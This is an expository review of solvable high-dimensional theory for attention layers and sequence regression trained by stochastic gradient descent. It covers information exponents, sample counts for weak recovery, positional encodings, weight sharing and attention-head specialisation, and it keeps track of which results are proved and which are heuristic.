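# Solvable high-dimensional models of attention and sequence regression trained by SGD: what they capture and what they leave out

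## Background: attention layers, hidden directions and order parameters

Solvable models of attention are simplified versions of the attention layer, the component of a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that mixes information between the words of a text. Theorists can often calculate in advance where training will take the weights of a single attention layer on artificial data, which nobody can do for a full-size transformer. Since 2024, a series of papers, most of them from neighbouring laboratories at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), has shown that when the vectors representing words are very long, a few summary numbers are enough to predict how well such a layer performs. In several cases, the same numbers also track how the layer changes during training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the field's basic training algorithm.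 These results depend on many simplifications, and how much of real training the models capture is an open question.

### What an attention layer computes

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of L tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each a vector of d numbers. In the design from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key measures how much j matters to i. The layer divides token i's scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each query and key, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1, and the output for token i is the average of all the values under those weights.

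In an example with three tokens and d_k = 4, suppose the first token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √d_k = 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, add up to 11.11, so the first token's attention row is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). If the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 14.2. Without the division, the row would be (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), which is close to picking a single token. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d_k because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes.

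A layer usually runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had d = 512 and eight heads with d_k = 64. The formula does not depend on a token's position in the sequence, so transformers also add to each token a vector that depends only on position, called a positional encoding.

Queries and keys affect the scores only through one d × d matrix S, the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, whose rank is at most d_k. Much of the theory divides into low-rank models, which hold this rank fixed as d grows, and high-rank models, which let it grow with d. Holding the rank fixed makes the mathematics far easier. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* that the high-rank case is the practical one, because the width of a head can grow with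 d when the number of heads stays the same. But if head width stays at 64 and the number of heads grows with d, the low-rank description is closer, so the choice is less clear than they suggest.

The solvable models simplify the layer further. Tokens are usually independent Gaussian vectors, the value matrix is the identity, and there is no feed-forward network after the attention. Many models use one matrix for both queries and keys. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, even make the query a constant, so that a token's score is its dot product with a single learned vector. They point out that a published image model, the detection transformer, has attention of this kind in its decoder.

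### A known target with a hidden direction

Nobody knows the exact function a language model should learn, so nobody can calculate how far the model is from it. Theorists avoid this problem with a teacher-student setup. They choose a target function, the teacher, and use it to label random inputs. They then train a second model, the student, on those inputs and labels alone. Because the theorists also know the teacher's weights, they can compare the student with the teacher at every step.

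The simplest teacher of interest is the single-index model, which Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace back through decades of statistics. The input x has d entries, but the label depends on one combination of them:

y = g(v · x) + noise.

Here v is a unit vector called the hidden direction, and g is a function of one variable called the link function. A model with several hidden directions is called a multi-index model.

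Suppose the student has the same link function and its own unit vector w, so that its output is g(w · x), and the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians. Then w · x and v · x are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is the overlap m = w · v. These values fully determine their joint distribution, so the population risk (the squared error averaged over all possible inputs) can depend on the d weights only through m. A quantity like m is called an order parameter, a term from statistical physics, where one number, such as the magnetisation of a magnet, summarises the state of many atoms.

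The dependence on m has an explicit form. Hermite polynomials h_0, h_1, h_2 and so on are the natural building blocks for functions of a Gaussian variable: the average of h_j times h_k is 0 unless j = k, and for two Gaussians with correlation m the average of h_k of one times h_k of the other is m^k. Write the link function as a sum of terms c_k h_k and expand the square. The result, as Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, state it, is

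R(m) = 2 Σ c_k² (1 − m^k) + noise variance.

Without the noise term, the risk is 2(1 − m) for g(z) = z, 4(1 − m²) for g(z) = z², and 12(1 − m³) for g(z) = z³ − 3z. In each case it depends on the thousands or millions of weights only through m. This reduction relies mainly on the inputs being Gaussian. With other inputs, the two projections need not be jointly Gaussian, and the risk may then depend on further details of w.

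Sequences need only a small extension. In a sequence single-index model, the label depends on the L projections of the tokens on v, and the student's L projections correlate with them through the same m. In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) add positional encodings to the student, which contribute one more number per position, so the risk is a function of L + 1 variables instead of d.

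### How many samples SGD needs

One-pass SGD draws a fresh sample or batch, takes one gradient descent step on its loss, and discards it. The number of samples n is then the number of steps times the batch size, so at a fixed batch size, training for more steps requires more data. Because samples are never reused, there is no training set to memorise, and each step follows the gradient of the population risk on average. Ben Arous and colleagues analysed a spherical version, which rescales w to unit length after each step.

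Training is difficult at the start because a random unit vector in d dimensions has an overlap m of only about 1/√d with any given direction, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. At that overlap, the slope of the risk curve has size 2 for g(z) = z, 0.08 for z² and 0.0036 for z³ − 3z. The slope there depends mainly on the lowest power of m in the risk. This power is the information exponent, the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero. The link functions z, the S-shaped sigmoid and max(z, 0) all have exponent 1, while z² and |z| have exponent 2. The cubic z³ also has exponent 1, but subtracting 3z removes exactly its linear component and raises the exponent to 3.

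Weak recovery is the moment when the overlap first exceeds some constant, say 0.1, that does not shrink as d grows. Ben Arous and colleagues proved how many samples that takes:

| Information exponent k | Order of samples for weak recovery | With d = 1,000, constants aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 or more | d^(k−1) | 1,000,000 for k = 3 |

With far fewer samples than these numbers, the overlap stays at zero in the limit. With more, including an extra factor of log d at k = 2 and (log d)² at k ≥ 3, w converges to v. Both results assume bounds on the size of the gradient noise, step sizes within a stated range and a start on the correct side of the sphere. The convergence result also assumes that the risk falls steadily as m rises from 0 to 1.

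These powers follow from a short calculation. Let the step size be δ/d. Near the start, one step raises m on average by about (δ/d) m^(k−1). For k = 1, this increase is constant, and order d/δ steps suffice. For k = 2, m grows exponentially, and climbing from 1/√d to a constant takes longer by a factor of log d. For k ≥ 3, early growth is slower still, and the climb takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps. Each step also changes m randomly by about δ/d, and after n steps these changes add up to about δ√n/d. To keep this noise from overwhelming an initial overlap of 1/√d, δ must be at most about √(d/n). Substituting the largest allowed δ into n = d^(k/2)/δ gives n = d^(k−1).

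Once w has a visible overlap with v, the rest of training takes only order d samples, whatever the exponent. For k ≥ 2, nearly all the data is therefore spent reaching that overlap. Ben Arous and colleagues ran simulations at d = 3,000 with 300,000 samples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and in both cases the overlap stayed near zero for most of the run. When they started at an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million samples were enough for either function. The theory thus predicts by default that the loss will stay flat for a long time and then drop quickly, with no change in the data or the step size.

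The exponent depends on the algorithm and the loss as much as on the target, so it does not measure the target's difficulty alone. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) ties the d^(k−1) count to single-pass training with the squared loss, and describes how transforming the labels beforehand can lower the effective exponent. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) also notes that the exponent can change with the algorithm, for example when samples are reused. Bruna and Hsu point out that order d samples generally contain enough information to locate v, given unlimited computing time, so the million samples in the table are the number needed by one training method, not a minimum for the target.

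### Three ways to an exact curve

The oldest method derives closed equations for the order parameters under one-pass SGD. In the mid-1990s Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, did this for two-layer networks whose output is the sum of their hidden units. Their order parameters are the overlaps of the student's units with one another and with the teacher's units. Each step has size of order 1/d, so n/d acts as a continuous time. The equations are closed because the average change per step depends only on the overlaps themselves. When three student units learned from three teacher units, all three first learned nearly the same mixture of the teacher units, and the error plateaued near 0.02. Small differences from the random initialization then grew until each student unit matched one teacher unit. Attention heads in the newer models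 separate by a similar mechanism.

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that, for bounded, smooth activation functions, SGD stays within a constant times 1/√d of the curve these equations predict, as long as n is at most a fixed multiple of d. Escaping from zero overlap can take d log d samples or more, which is outside this range. In the limit of infinite d, the starting overlap is zero, and if zero is a stationary point, the solution stays there. Users of the method therefore have to supply a small initial overlap. Saad and Solla used values up to 10^−12, while Sagitova and colleagues start the equations from the overlaps they measure in each simulation, because the escape time varies between runs.

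Closure is not automatic for attention. Sagitova and colleagues prove closure for several heads in a limit of small steps or large batches. Arnaboldi and colleagues derive their sample counts by assuming that a differential equation approximates SGD. Xu and colleagues prove that at high rank the risk still depends on finitely many numbers, but that for the usual query-key parametrisations the equations for these numbers involve further numbers, which need their own equations, and so on without end. They also prove that truncating this hierarchy causes an error that shrinks exponentially as the cut-off increases.

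When the student trains on a fixed dataset, it reuses samples, so the argument for one-pass SGD fails. Physicists then use the replica method. It starts from Z, a sum over all possible weight settings in which those with lower training loss count for more, and it needs the average of log Z over random datasets. That average is intractable directly, but the average of Z^s for a whole number s is manageable because it describes s copies, or replicas, of the student with the same data. The calculation then treats s as continuous and takes it to zero, where (Z^s − 1)/s tends to log Z. It usually also assumes replica symmetry, meaning that all pairs of copies overlap equally. The result is a small set of self-consistent equations for the order parameters of the empirical risk minimiser, the weights with the lowest regularised training loss.

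The method is heuristic because neither the extrapolation to s = 0 nor the symmetry is justified in general, though it has a good record. According to *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), mathematicians have proved replica-symmetric predictions for convex losses and, under specific conditions, for some non-convex ones. For the paper's own multi-head layer, whose loss is not convex, the prediction remains an assumption that simulations support. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) derives equations of the same type for a tied low-rank layer, and Arnaboldi and colleagues class that analysis as heuristic too. The equations locate minima of the training loss and can identify the lowest one, but even if they were proved, they would not show which minimum SGD would reach.

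The remaining method, approximate message passing, is itself an algorithm. Each round, it predicts the projections of every sample from its current estimate of the hidden directions, compares them with the labels, and updates the estimate. Reusing the same data would normally correlate the estimate with the noise in that data. To prevent this, the algorithm subtracts a correction computed from the previous round. For large d, the estimate then behaves like the true directions, rescaled, plus fresh Gaussian noise, and a short recursion for the overlap, called state evolution, tracks the algorithm's performance exactly.

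Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, apply it to several stacked low-rank layers, where there are rigorous results for both the algorithm and the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest error any method could reach from n samples. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, treat high-rank layers and derive the optimal error by the replica method. They believe a proof is within reach. Their algorithm attains the optimal error when the equations have a single solution, but may not when they have several. In both papers the algorithm is given the link function and the distribution of the teacher's weights. SGD doesn't have this information, so these curves serve better as a benchmark for training than as a description of it.

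### The models to come

The sample counts in the table below scale with the number of unknowns, which is of order d for a fixed number of hidden directions and of order d² for a hidden matrix of high rank. The seven papers share an author, Lenka Zdeborová of EPFL, and use many of the same methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent derivations would be.

| Model | Hidden directions | Rank of the query-key matrix | Heads | Sample scale | What is solved |
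|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnaboldi and colleagues | One | 1, tied | One | d, d log² d or d^(k−1), where k is the sequence information exponent | Training |
| Sagitova and colleagues | Fixed number | One learned vector per head, constant query | Fixed number | d for the average signal, then d log d for heads to specialise | Training |
| Xu and colleagues | Number grows with d | Grows with d, tied or untied | Fixed number | d² log d | Training, through an infinite hierarchy |
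| Cui and colleagues | Fixed number | Fixed, tied | One | Proportional to d | End point: minimiser of the training loss |
| Catteau and colleagues | Fixed number | One learned vector per head, constant query | Fixed number | Proportional to d | End point: minimiser of the training loss |
| Troiani and colleagues | Fixed number, spread over several layers | Fixed, tied | One per layer | Proportional to d | End point: Bayes-optimal error and message passing |
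| Boncoraglio and colleagues | Number grows with d | Proportional to d, tied | One per layer | Proportional to d² | End point: Bayes-optimal error and message passing |

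## One-pass SGD with one hidden direction

The simplest of these models has one attention head, one hidden direction and a fresh sample at every training step. Arnaboldi and colleagues solved it using a class of targets that Cui and colleagues had introduced a year earlier to study training on a fixed dataset. Arnaboldi and colleagues mainly ask how many samples SGD needs before the weights hold any information about the target, and how this number depends on the target, the positional encoding and the sequence length.

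### The layer and its target

Let X be the L × d matrix whose rows are the tokens, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. The layer has a single weight vector w of length √d and computes

f_w(X) = R[softmax((X + P/√d) w wᵀ (X + P/√d)ᵀ)].

The rows of P are the positional encodings. Each token's query and key both equal its dot product with w. The softmax turns the pairwise products of these numbers into an L × L matrix of attention weights. The map R converts that matrix into a label, for example by adding up its diagonal.

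The target is a sequence single-index model, y = g(Xw*), where the hidden direction w* also has length √d and g can be any function of the L projections. Without positional encodings, the layer has the same form, so it can only learn functions in this class.

Training starts from a random w and repeats one update with step size γ, where ℓ is the squared error on a new sample:

w ← √d · (w − γ∇ℓ) / ‖w − γ∇ℓ‖.

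The division is meant to simplify the mathematics by keeping the length of w fixed, as in the spherical SGD of Ben Arous and colleagues.

The risk reduces to L + 1 order parameters in the same way as for a single vector. Let z*_i be token i's projection on the hidden direction and z_i its projection on w, including the positional encoding. The content overlap m = w · w*/d is the correlation between z*_i and z_i, and the positional overlap e_i = P_i · w/√d is the mean of z_i. The reduction is exact for Gaussian tokens at every d.

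The reduced risk can still take a lot of computation. It is an average over 2L Gaussian variables, which Arnaboldi and colleagues evaluate numerically on a grid with 17 points per variable. The grid has 83,521 points for two tokens and would have about 5 × 10^19 for eight. Their plots of the risk all use two tokens with opposite encodings, P_1 = −P_2, so the risk depends only on m and one number, e.

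### A case worked by hand

One version of the layer needs no numerical integration. This version, a form of linear attention, has no positional encodings or softmax and averages the scores over all pairs of tokens. Its output is S², where S = (z_1 + … + z_L)/√L is a standard Gaussian variable. The target is the sum of He_2(z*_i) over all tokens, where He_2(z) = z² − 1 is the unnormalised second Hermite polynomial.

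The risk has three parts. The label's mean square is 2L, and the mean of S⁴ is 3. Each token's term in the label has an average product of 2(m/√L)² with S², so the L terms together contribute 2m², and expanding the square multiplies this by −2. The result is

R(m) = 2L + 3 − 4m².

For very small steps, SGD follows the downhill slope of this risk along the sphere:

dm/dt = 8m(1 − m²)/d,

where t is the number of steps times γ. With d = 1,000, a typical initial overlap is 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032, and reaching 0.5 from there takes t ≈ 363. At γ = 0.005 that is about 72,600 steps, each with its own sample.

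Going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes a further 312, so at this dimension the search for the hidden direction is barely longer than the rest of training. At d = 1,000,000, the search lasts about 0.79d and the rest about 0.31d. A target of this kind therefore produces a visible but not overwhelming plateau. The loss is also a poor measure of what the weights have learned. With eight tokens, it falls only from 19 to 15 as w goes from random to perfectly aligned, because S² is the wrong function of the projections.

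Finite steps add a second effect. The random part of each gradient lengthens w, and rescaling w to its old length shrinks every overlap slightly. Assumption 2 of the paper, the gradient-flow approximation, replaces SGD by a differential equation with two terms: the downhill slope, and a shrinkage proportional to γ times the mean squared gradient. Working out the shrinkage for this example gives, for small m,

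dm/dt ≈ (8m/d)[1 − γ(2L + 15)].

With two tokens and γ = 0.005, the correction slows early growth by about 10%. A larger step speeds up learning only up to a limit, because above γ = 1/19 ≈ 0.053 the bracket is negative and the equation predicts that m will stay near zero however long training lasts.

### The sequence information exponent

The second power of m in this risk comes from the second-degree polynomials in the target. For a general target, multiply the label by one Hermite polynomial for each token, with degrees k_1, …, k_L, and take the average. The sequence information exponent is the lowest total degree above zero at which some such average does not vanish:

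min { k_1 + … + k_L > 0 : E[He_{k_1}(z_1) ⋯ He_{k_L}(z_L) g(z)] ≠ 0 }.

The first few polynomials are He_0 = 1, He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z and He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The table lists examples from Arnaboldi and colleagues, with the sample count from their Theorem 1, which treats L as a constant.

| Target g(z*) | Exponent | Order of samples for weak recovery |
|---|---|---|
| z*_1 + … + z*_L | 1 | d |
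| z*_1 z*_2 | 2 | d log² d |
| He_1(z*_1)He_4(z*_2) + He_2(z*_3)He_2(z*_4) | 4 | d³ |
| Any target with exponent k ≥ 3 | k | d^(k−1) |

Degrees add up across tokens. In the product z*_1 z*_2, only the two tokens together carry information about the average label, so the exponent is 2. In the third row, the first term has total degree 5 and the second has total degree 4, so the exponent is 4, the lower of the two.

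The learner needs a non-zero coefficient of the same order, or the target's signal does not affect its gradient. In an attention layer without positional encodings, the scores stay the same when every token changes sign, so the layer has only even-degree terms and cannot learn a target with an odd exponent. Arnaboldi and colleagues avoid this by using a positional encoding that contains a multiple of w. The encoding shifts each z_i by a constant c_i, and the products of these constants with the projections break the symmetry.

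The sample counts come from the same balance between signal and noise as for single vectors. For exponent 2, the solution of the differential equation escapes after a time t of order d log d, and the noise limits γ to order 1/log d, so escape takes order d log² d steps.

For exponent 2, the paper also gives a count of d log d in its analysis of a target that blends attention by content with a fixed positional pattern. The risk for this target can have two competing minima. The count lacks the second factor of log d because the analysis holds γ fixed as d grows.

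### How much of the theorem is proved

Theorem 1 is about SGD on sequence models in general, but its formal proof in the paper's Appendix C covers only a learner of the form σ(S), where σ is a function of one variable, without positional encodings. Setting σ(S) = S² gives the linear attention of the worked case. The evidence for softmax attention is a simulation at d = 1,000, in which the softmax and linear layers' escape rates depended on L in the same way but had different constants. The softmax layer escaped faster on long enough sequences. The proof also assumes that m starts positive and that the relevant coefficients are nonnegative, which choosing the sign of the step size at random ensures with probability one half.

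Within that setting, Arnaboldi and colleagues prove the escape times of the differential equation up to constants. To pass from the equation to SGD itself, they rely on Ben Arous and colleagues when there is one overlap and on their own earlier paper, *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), when there are several. These results give an upper bound on the number of samples for a suitably small γ. They assume that a larger γ could not lower this number, because the shrinkage term then traps the equation's solution near zero overlap, but they say that directly proving that SGD fails in this range is difficult.

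Newer work on ordinary, non-sequential inputs shows that neither simplification, the sphere or the tiny steps, causes the slow start. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that plain SGD, with no rescaling of the weights, still needs about d^(k−1) samples, or d when k is 1, up to logarithms. Their result allows much larger steps than the analysis of Ben Arous and colleagues, about 30,000 times larger for d = 1,000 and k = 4, ignoring constants.

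This lower bound requires a bounded target and the correlation loss, which rewards agreement between output and label instead of penalising their squared difference. Because a flattened sequence is one long vector with L hidden directions, the theorem can apply to a network with position-specific weights, but not to one that forces the weights to be equal across positions.

With the squared loss, large steps may be more useful than Arnaboldi and colleagues assume. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) argues that changing the learning rate, like reusing samples, can change which exponent governs SGD. The rates in the table are best read as rates for small-step, one-pass training.

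The differential equation is also limited when noise is strong from the beginning. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) studies single-vector models with exponent 2 or more at a step size that corresponds to a constant γ here. Over order d steps, the solution of the limiting equation stays at zero overlap, while the overlap multiplied by √d follows a random process whose noise does not vanish as d grows. A smooth curve for m is therefore reliable only when the steps are small enough for the initial overlap to stand out from the noise.

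### What positional encodings change

Positional encodings can shorten the escape even though they appear only in the learner, not in the target. Adding them makes the risk depend on e as well as m, and setting e to zero recovers the original risk. Every term that made the risk vary with m is therefore still there, so the lowest order in the expansion around the starting point can fall but cannot rise. Arnaboldi and colleagues state this as a lemma. Their appendix does not contain the proof they announce, but the argument above is enough.

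Their example has two tokens with opposite encodings, a learner that outputs the sum of the diagonal of the attention matrix, and the target

g(z*) = 4/3 + He_4(z*_1) + 2He_4(z*_2).

Adding encodings lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. Ignoring constants, this reduces the sample count at d = 1,000 from a billion to about 48,000.

The saving comes from growth in the positional overlap e, however. The paper counts the target as weakly recovered when the combined length of (e, m) passes a threshold, whichever overlap has grown. All the non-constant terms of this target have degree 4, so m still enters the risk only as m⁴, whatever the value of e. The new second-order term depends on e alone, and it appears because the average label is 4/3 and the encodings let the layer adjust its average output without any information about w*. SGD therefore leaves its starting point quickly, but in the positional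 direction. Arnaboldi and colleagues note that the global minimum has not moved and that SGD can converge to a new local minimum instead.

A lower exponent may not speed up the escape. For the target He_4(z*_1) + He_4(z*_2), the encodings again add a second-order term, but the risk rises as e grows. SGD pushes e back towards zero, and m has to escape through the fourth-order term as before. Ben Arous and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the first non-zero derivative of the risk to be negative. The definition of the exponent for sequences only requires a coefficient to be non-zero, so with positional encodings the coefficient's sign needs a separate check.

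### Sharing weights across positions

An attention layer applies the same weights w to every token, whereas a fully connected network would treat the sequence as one vector of Ld numbers, with separate weights w_i for each position. Arnaboldi and colleagues measure the benefit of sharing by comparing a learner with shared weights to one with position-specific weights. Both learners apply σ to a sum of projections divided by √L. The gain is the number of steps to weak recovery with position-specific weights divided by the number with shared weights.

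Their Theorem 2 expresses the gain through C, the array of the target's lowest-order Hermite coefficients. The formula divides the sum of C's entries by C's operator norm (for a matrix, the most it can stretch a unit vector) and squares the result, with an extra factor of L when the exponent is 1. It gives the order of the gain when the exponent is 1 or 2, or when the target is a sum of one-token functions, and a lower bound otherwise. In the worked case, C is proportional to the L × L identity matrix, so its entries add up to L times its norm and the predicted gain is L². The largest gain the formula allows is L^k for exponent k ≥ 2, and L² for exponent 1.

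With position-specific weights, the risk in the worked case is 2L + 3 − (4/L) Σ m_i², where m_i is the overlap of w_i with the hidden direction. Each m_i grows L times more slowly than the shared m, because w_i receives a signal from only one token per sample, while the shared w receives one from all L.

The other factor of L comes from the step size. According to Appendix E of the paper, the largest usable step for this target grows in proportion to L with shared weights but stays constant with specific weights. In simulations at d = 1,000 with σ(S) = max(S, 0) and step sizes scaled this way, the measured gain grew as L². When both networks used the same step size, γ = 0.005, the gain grew only as L.

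The second factor is much less secure than the first. The proof bounds the mean squared gradient by constants times d and does not track how those constants depend on L. The worked case is simple enough to track them. With position-specific weights, early growth follows

dm_i/dt ≈ (8m_i/(Ld))[1 − γ(2L + 15)].

Without shared weights, both the signal and the shrinkage are L times smaller, so the bracket is the same and both networks have the same largest step. That step shrinks as L grows because the variance of the label is 2L. If each network uses its best step, the gain is therefore L, as a simple parameter count would suggest. The simulated gain of L² is consistent with this. Below the limit, a step L times larger makes either network L times faster, but only the shared network was given the larger step. The L² gain therefore depends on particular step-size scalings, while both the equations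 and the simulations support a gain of L.

Sharing weights can also slow or prevent learning. For the targets z*_1 − z*_2 and z*_1² − z*_2², the two tokens pull the shared weights in opposite directions and the signals cancel exactly. The entries of C sum to zero in both cases, and in simulations the position-specific network learned the target while the shared one did not. Partial cancellation only slows learning: for z*_1 − 0.9z*_2, shared weights in the equations learn about ten times more slowly than position-specific ones at equal step sizes. Arnaboldi and colleagues suggest giving each position a random fixed coefficient, which would almost surely prevent exact cancellation, but they leave studying this to future work.

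## One-pass SGD with several attention heads

Trained attention heads often learn different functions. A one-head model cannot show how these differences arise, so Sagitova and colleagues solved a model of a layer with H heads and F hidden directions. The heads start with independent random weights of the same typical size, and the loss is symmetric across heads. One-pass SGD still separates them, starting with the strongest direction.

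### One relevant token among noise

Every sequence consists of L tokens of standard Gaussian noise. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal θ_1 v_1 + … + θ_F v_F. The hidden directions v_f are nearly orthogonal, have length close to 1 and stay fixed, while the position and the weights θ change with every sequence. The label is the token that contains the signal, including its noise. The task extends single-location regression, which *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) introduced for a single direction.

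Two kinds of signal matter most. In the flipping signal, θ_1 is always √ν_1, while θ_2 is √ν_2 or −√ν_2 with equal probability. In the Gaussian signal, each θ_f is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ν_f. Both signals are faint relative to the noise. At d = 10,000, the noise in a token has length about 100, and the signal in the main simulation has length 2.

Head h has one weight vector w_h, scores each token by its dot product with w_h, and applies the softmax. The layer averages the heads' outputs. Because different tokens are nearly orthogonal and all have squared length close to d, the squared error divided by d reduces to

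loss = average of Σ_i (t_i − a_i)²,

where a_i is the heads' average attention to token i, and t_i is 1 for the relevant token and 0 for the others. A layer that attends equally to all tokens has a loss of 1 − 1/L.

The order parameters are the overlaps m_hf = w_h · v_f and an H × H matrix r, which describes the parts of the heads orthogonal to all hidden directions. With two heads and two directions, that makes seven numbers in place of 20,000 weights at d = 10,000. Sagitova and colleagues prove that in the high-dimensional limit these numbers follow the gradient of the loss downhill:

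dm/dτ = −∇_m loss, dr/dτ = −∇_r loss.

Here τ is the step size times the number of steps. The result requires the step size divided by the batch size to shrink faster than 1/d. This condition removes the gradient-noise term that slowed the one-head model, and it means that reaching any fixed τ takes somewhat more than order d samples.

### Together first, then apart

If the signal has a non-zero mean, all heads first move together towards that mean. According to Proposition III.3, after a time τ that does not grow with d, the heads have the same overlaps up to differences of order 1/√d, and these overlaps are proportional to the mean of θ. The proof uses the fact that swapping two heads leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient cannot separate heads with equal overlaps. At zero overlap, the gradient points along the mean signal.

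Directions whose weights average to zero affect the loss only from second order in m, so they produce no gradient at zero overlap. Unlike the mean, they behave like targets with information exponent 2, and SGD needs a time of order log d to learn them. Under Proposition III.4, which assumes some variance orthogonal to the mean, a weak mean signal and small initial weights, the heads then differ by an amount that does not shrink with d.

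Sagitova and colleagues state that this second phase takes on the order of d log d samples, but their appendix proves a slightly weaker result. Its upper bound is d^(1+2ζ) log d for any fixed ζ > 0, and the proof shows only that the heads escape with at least some constant probability, not that this probability approaches 1. The proof also covers only signals with zero mean. For other signals, the heads escape from a different saddle (a point where the gradient vanishes although the loss falls in some directions), and the authors say only that they believe similar reasoning applies.

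Their main simulation is one of these unproved cases. It used d = 10,000, L = 10, two heads and a flipping signal with ν_1 = ν_2 = 2. Each step had size 0.02 and used 10,000 new sequences. The heads began to learn the constant direction at τ ≈ 1, after about 50 steps and 500,000 sequences. Their overlaps with the flipping direction stayed near zero until τ ≈ 10, or about 5 million sequences, and then grew apart. The seven equations closely matched the simulated loss and overlaps when started from the values measured in the simulation. Both sample counts are far above d log d ≈ 92,000, because the rate leaves out constants and small steps require many batches.

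The directions can be detected from far fewer sequences than SGD needs to find them. Each label is the relevant token, so the labels' average points towards the mean signal, and the other directions add variance to the labels. For the Gaussian signal, Catteau and colleagues use the replica method to calculate that an optimal learner begins to recover a direction of strength ν once n exceeds d/ν². Expanding their equations for the flipping signal around zero overlap gives the same threshold, which is 2,500 sequences in the simulated case.

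### Why the heads split

The reason for the split is clearest with one hidden direction whose weight has mean 0 and variance ν. Let a_h be head h's overlap with this direction, and let A be the sum of these overlaps. Lemma III.1 expands the loss to second order around zero. Working out its constants for the standard softmax gives a change in loss of

(L − 1)/(H²L²) × [(1 + ν/L) A² − H(1 − 2/L) ν Σ a_h²].

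The A² term increases the error. To first order, the average attention to the relevant token rises or falls with A times the token's projection on the hidden direction. The signal is negative as often as positive, so this shift hurts as often as it helps, but squaring the error makes its average effect harmful. The other term reduces the error because the exponential is curved. If two heads have overlaps a and −a, the signal θ multiplies the relevant token's exponentials by e^(aθ) and e^(−aθ), and the average of these factors exceeds 1 whatever the sign of θ.

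Opposite heads have A = 0, which keeps the reduction in loss and removes the increase. With three or more tokens, splitting the heads lowers the loss for every ν > 0. Moving them together lowers it only if ν(1 − 3/L) > 1, so with L = 5 tokens and ν = 2 it would raise the loss.

Along the split, each overlap grows at the rate 2(L − 1)(L − 2)ν/(HL³). With several directions, the same calculation applies to each eigenvector of the covariance of θ, with its eigenvalue in place of ν, so the strongest direction is learned first. Suppose the variances are 8 and 2 and both overlaps start at 0.01. If the initial rates held throughout, the second overlap would be about 0.03 when the first reached 1.

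These rates are less reliable away from zero. In the main simulation, the heads visibly began to separate at about τ = 10. The formula gives a rate of 0.144 for that run, which would raise an overlap from 0.01 to only 0.04 by then. The run fell outside the lemma's assumptions because it had a strong mean signal and large initial weights.

### The order of the later splits

The lemma covers only the beginning of the split. Sagitova and colleagues claim that the heads then learn the remaining eigenvectors one at a time, from largest to smallest. They label this claim a "Result" and base it on the lemma, heuristic arguments about the shape of the loss, and numerical solutions of the flow.

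A second expansion, for uncorrelated directions with zero mean, explains the observed pattern. Once the heads have partly learned one direction, their overlaps with the next tend to grow in a pattern across heads that is orthogonal to the pattern for the first. For example, the overlaps of four heads might have signs +, +, −, − along the strongest direction and +, −, +, − along the second. Each head then mixes both directions, and the four heads cover all four sign combinations. With F directions there are 2^F combinations. By contrast, heads in solvable models of in-context regression tend to learn one direction or task each.

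In the numerical solutions, heads learn two directions of equal strength at the same time. With eight heads, random initial weights can lead too many heads to learn the same direction at first. Some of them later switch to the other direction, and the final split is even. The authors take this as a sign that extra heads help SGD avoid poor local minima, although they have no proof that SGD always avoids them.

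This order can also arise without SGD. Catteau and colleagues studied the same type of data and heads, but with a fixed dataset and a penalty on large weights. As n/d grows, the minimiser of the regularised loss picks up the Gaussian signal's directions from strongest to weakest, provided the penalty is large enough.

### Is there a sharp moment of specialisation?

Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the split is a phase transition in training time. Let η be the typical initial length of a head. They conjecture that, as d grows, the time of the split divided by log(√d/η) converges to a constant that does not depend on the random data, the starting weights or the small threshold that defines a split.

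The argument is heuristic. An overlap that starts near η/√d and grows exponentially at rate c takes a time of about log(√d/η)/c to reach order 1, plus a random amount that depends on its exact starting value. When this time is divided by the logarithm, the random part tends to zero, but slowly. At d = 10,000 and η = 1, the logarithm is only 4.6, so halving the initial overlap still delays the split by 15%. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, the spread in the rescaled time fell as η shrank, but it vanished only when d also grew, because c depends slightly on the random hidden directions.

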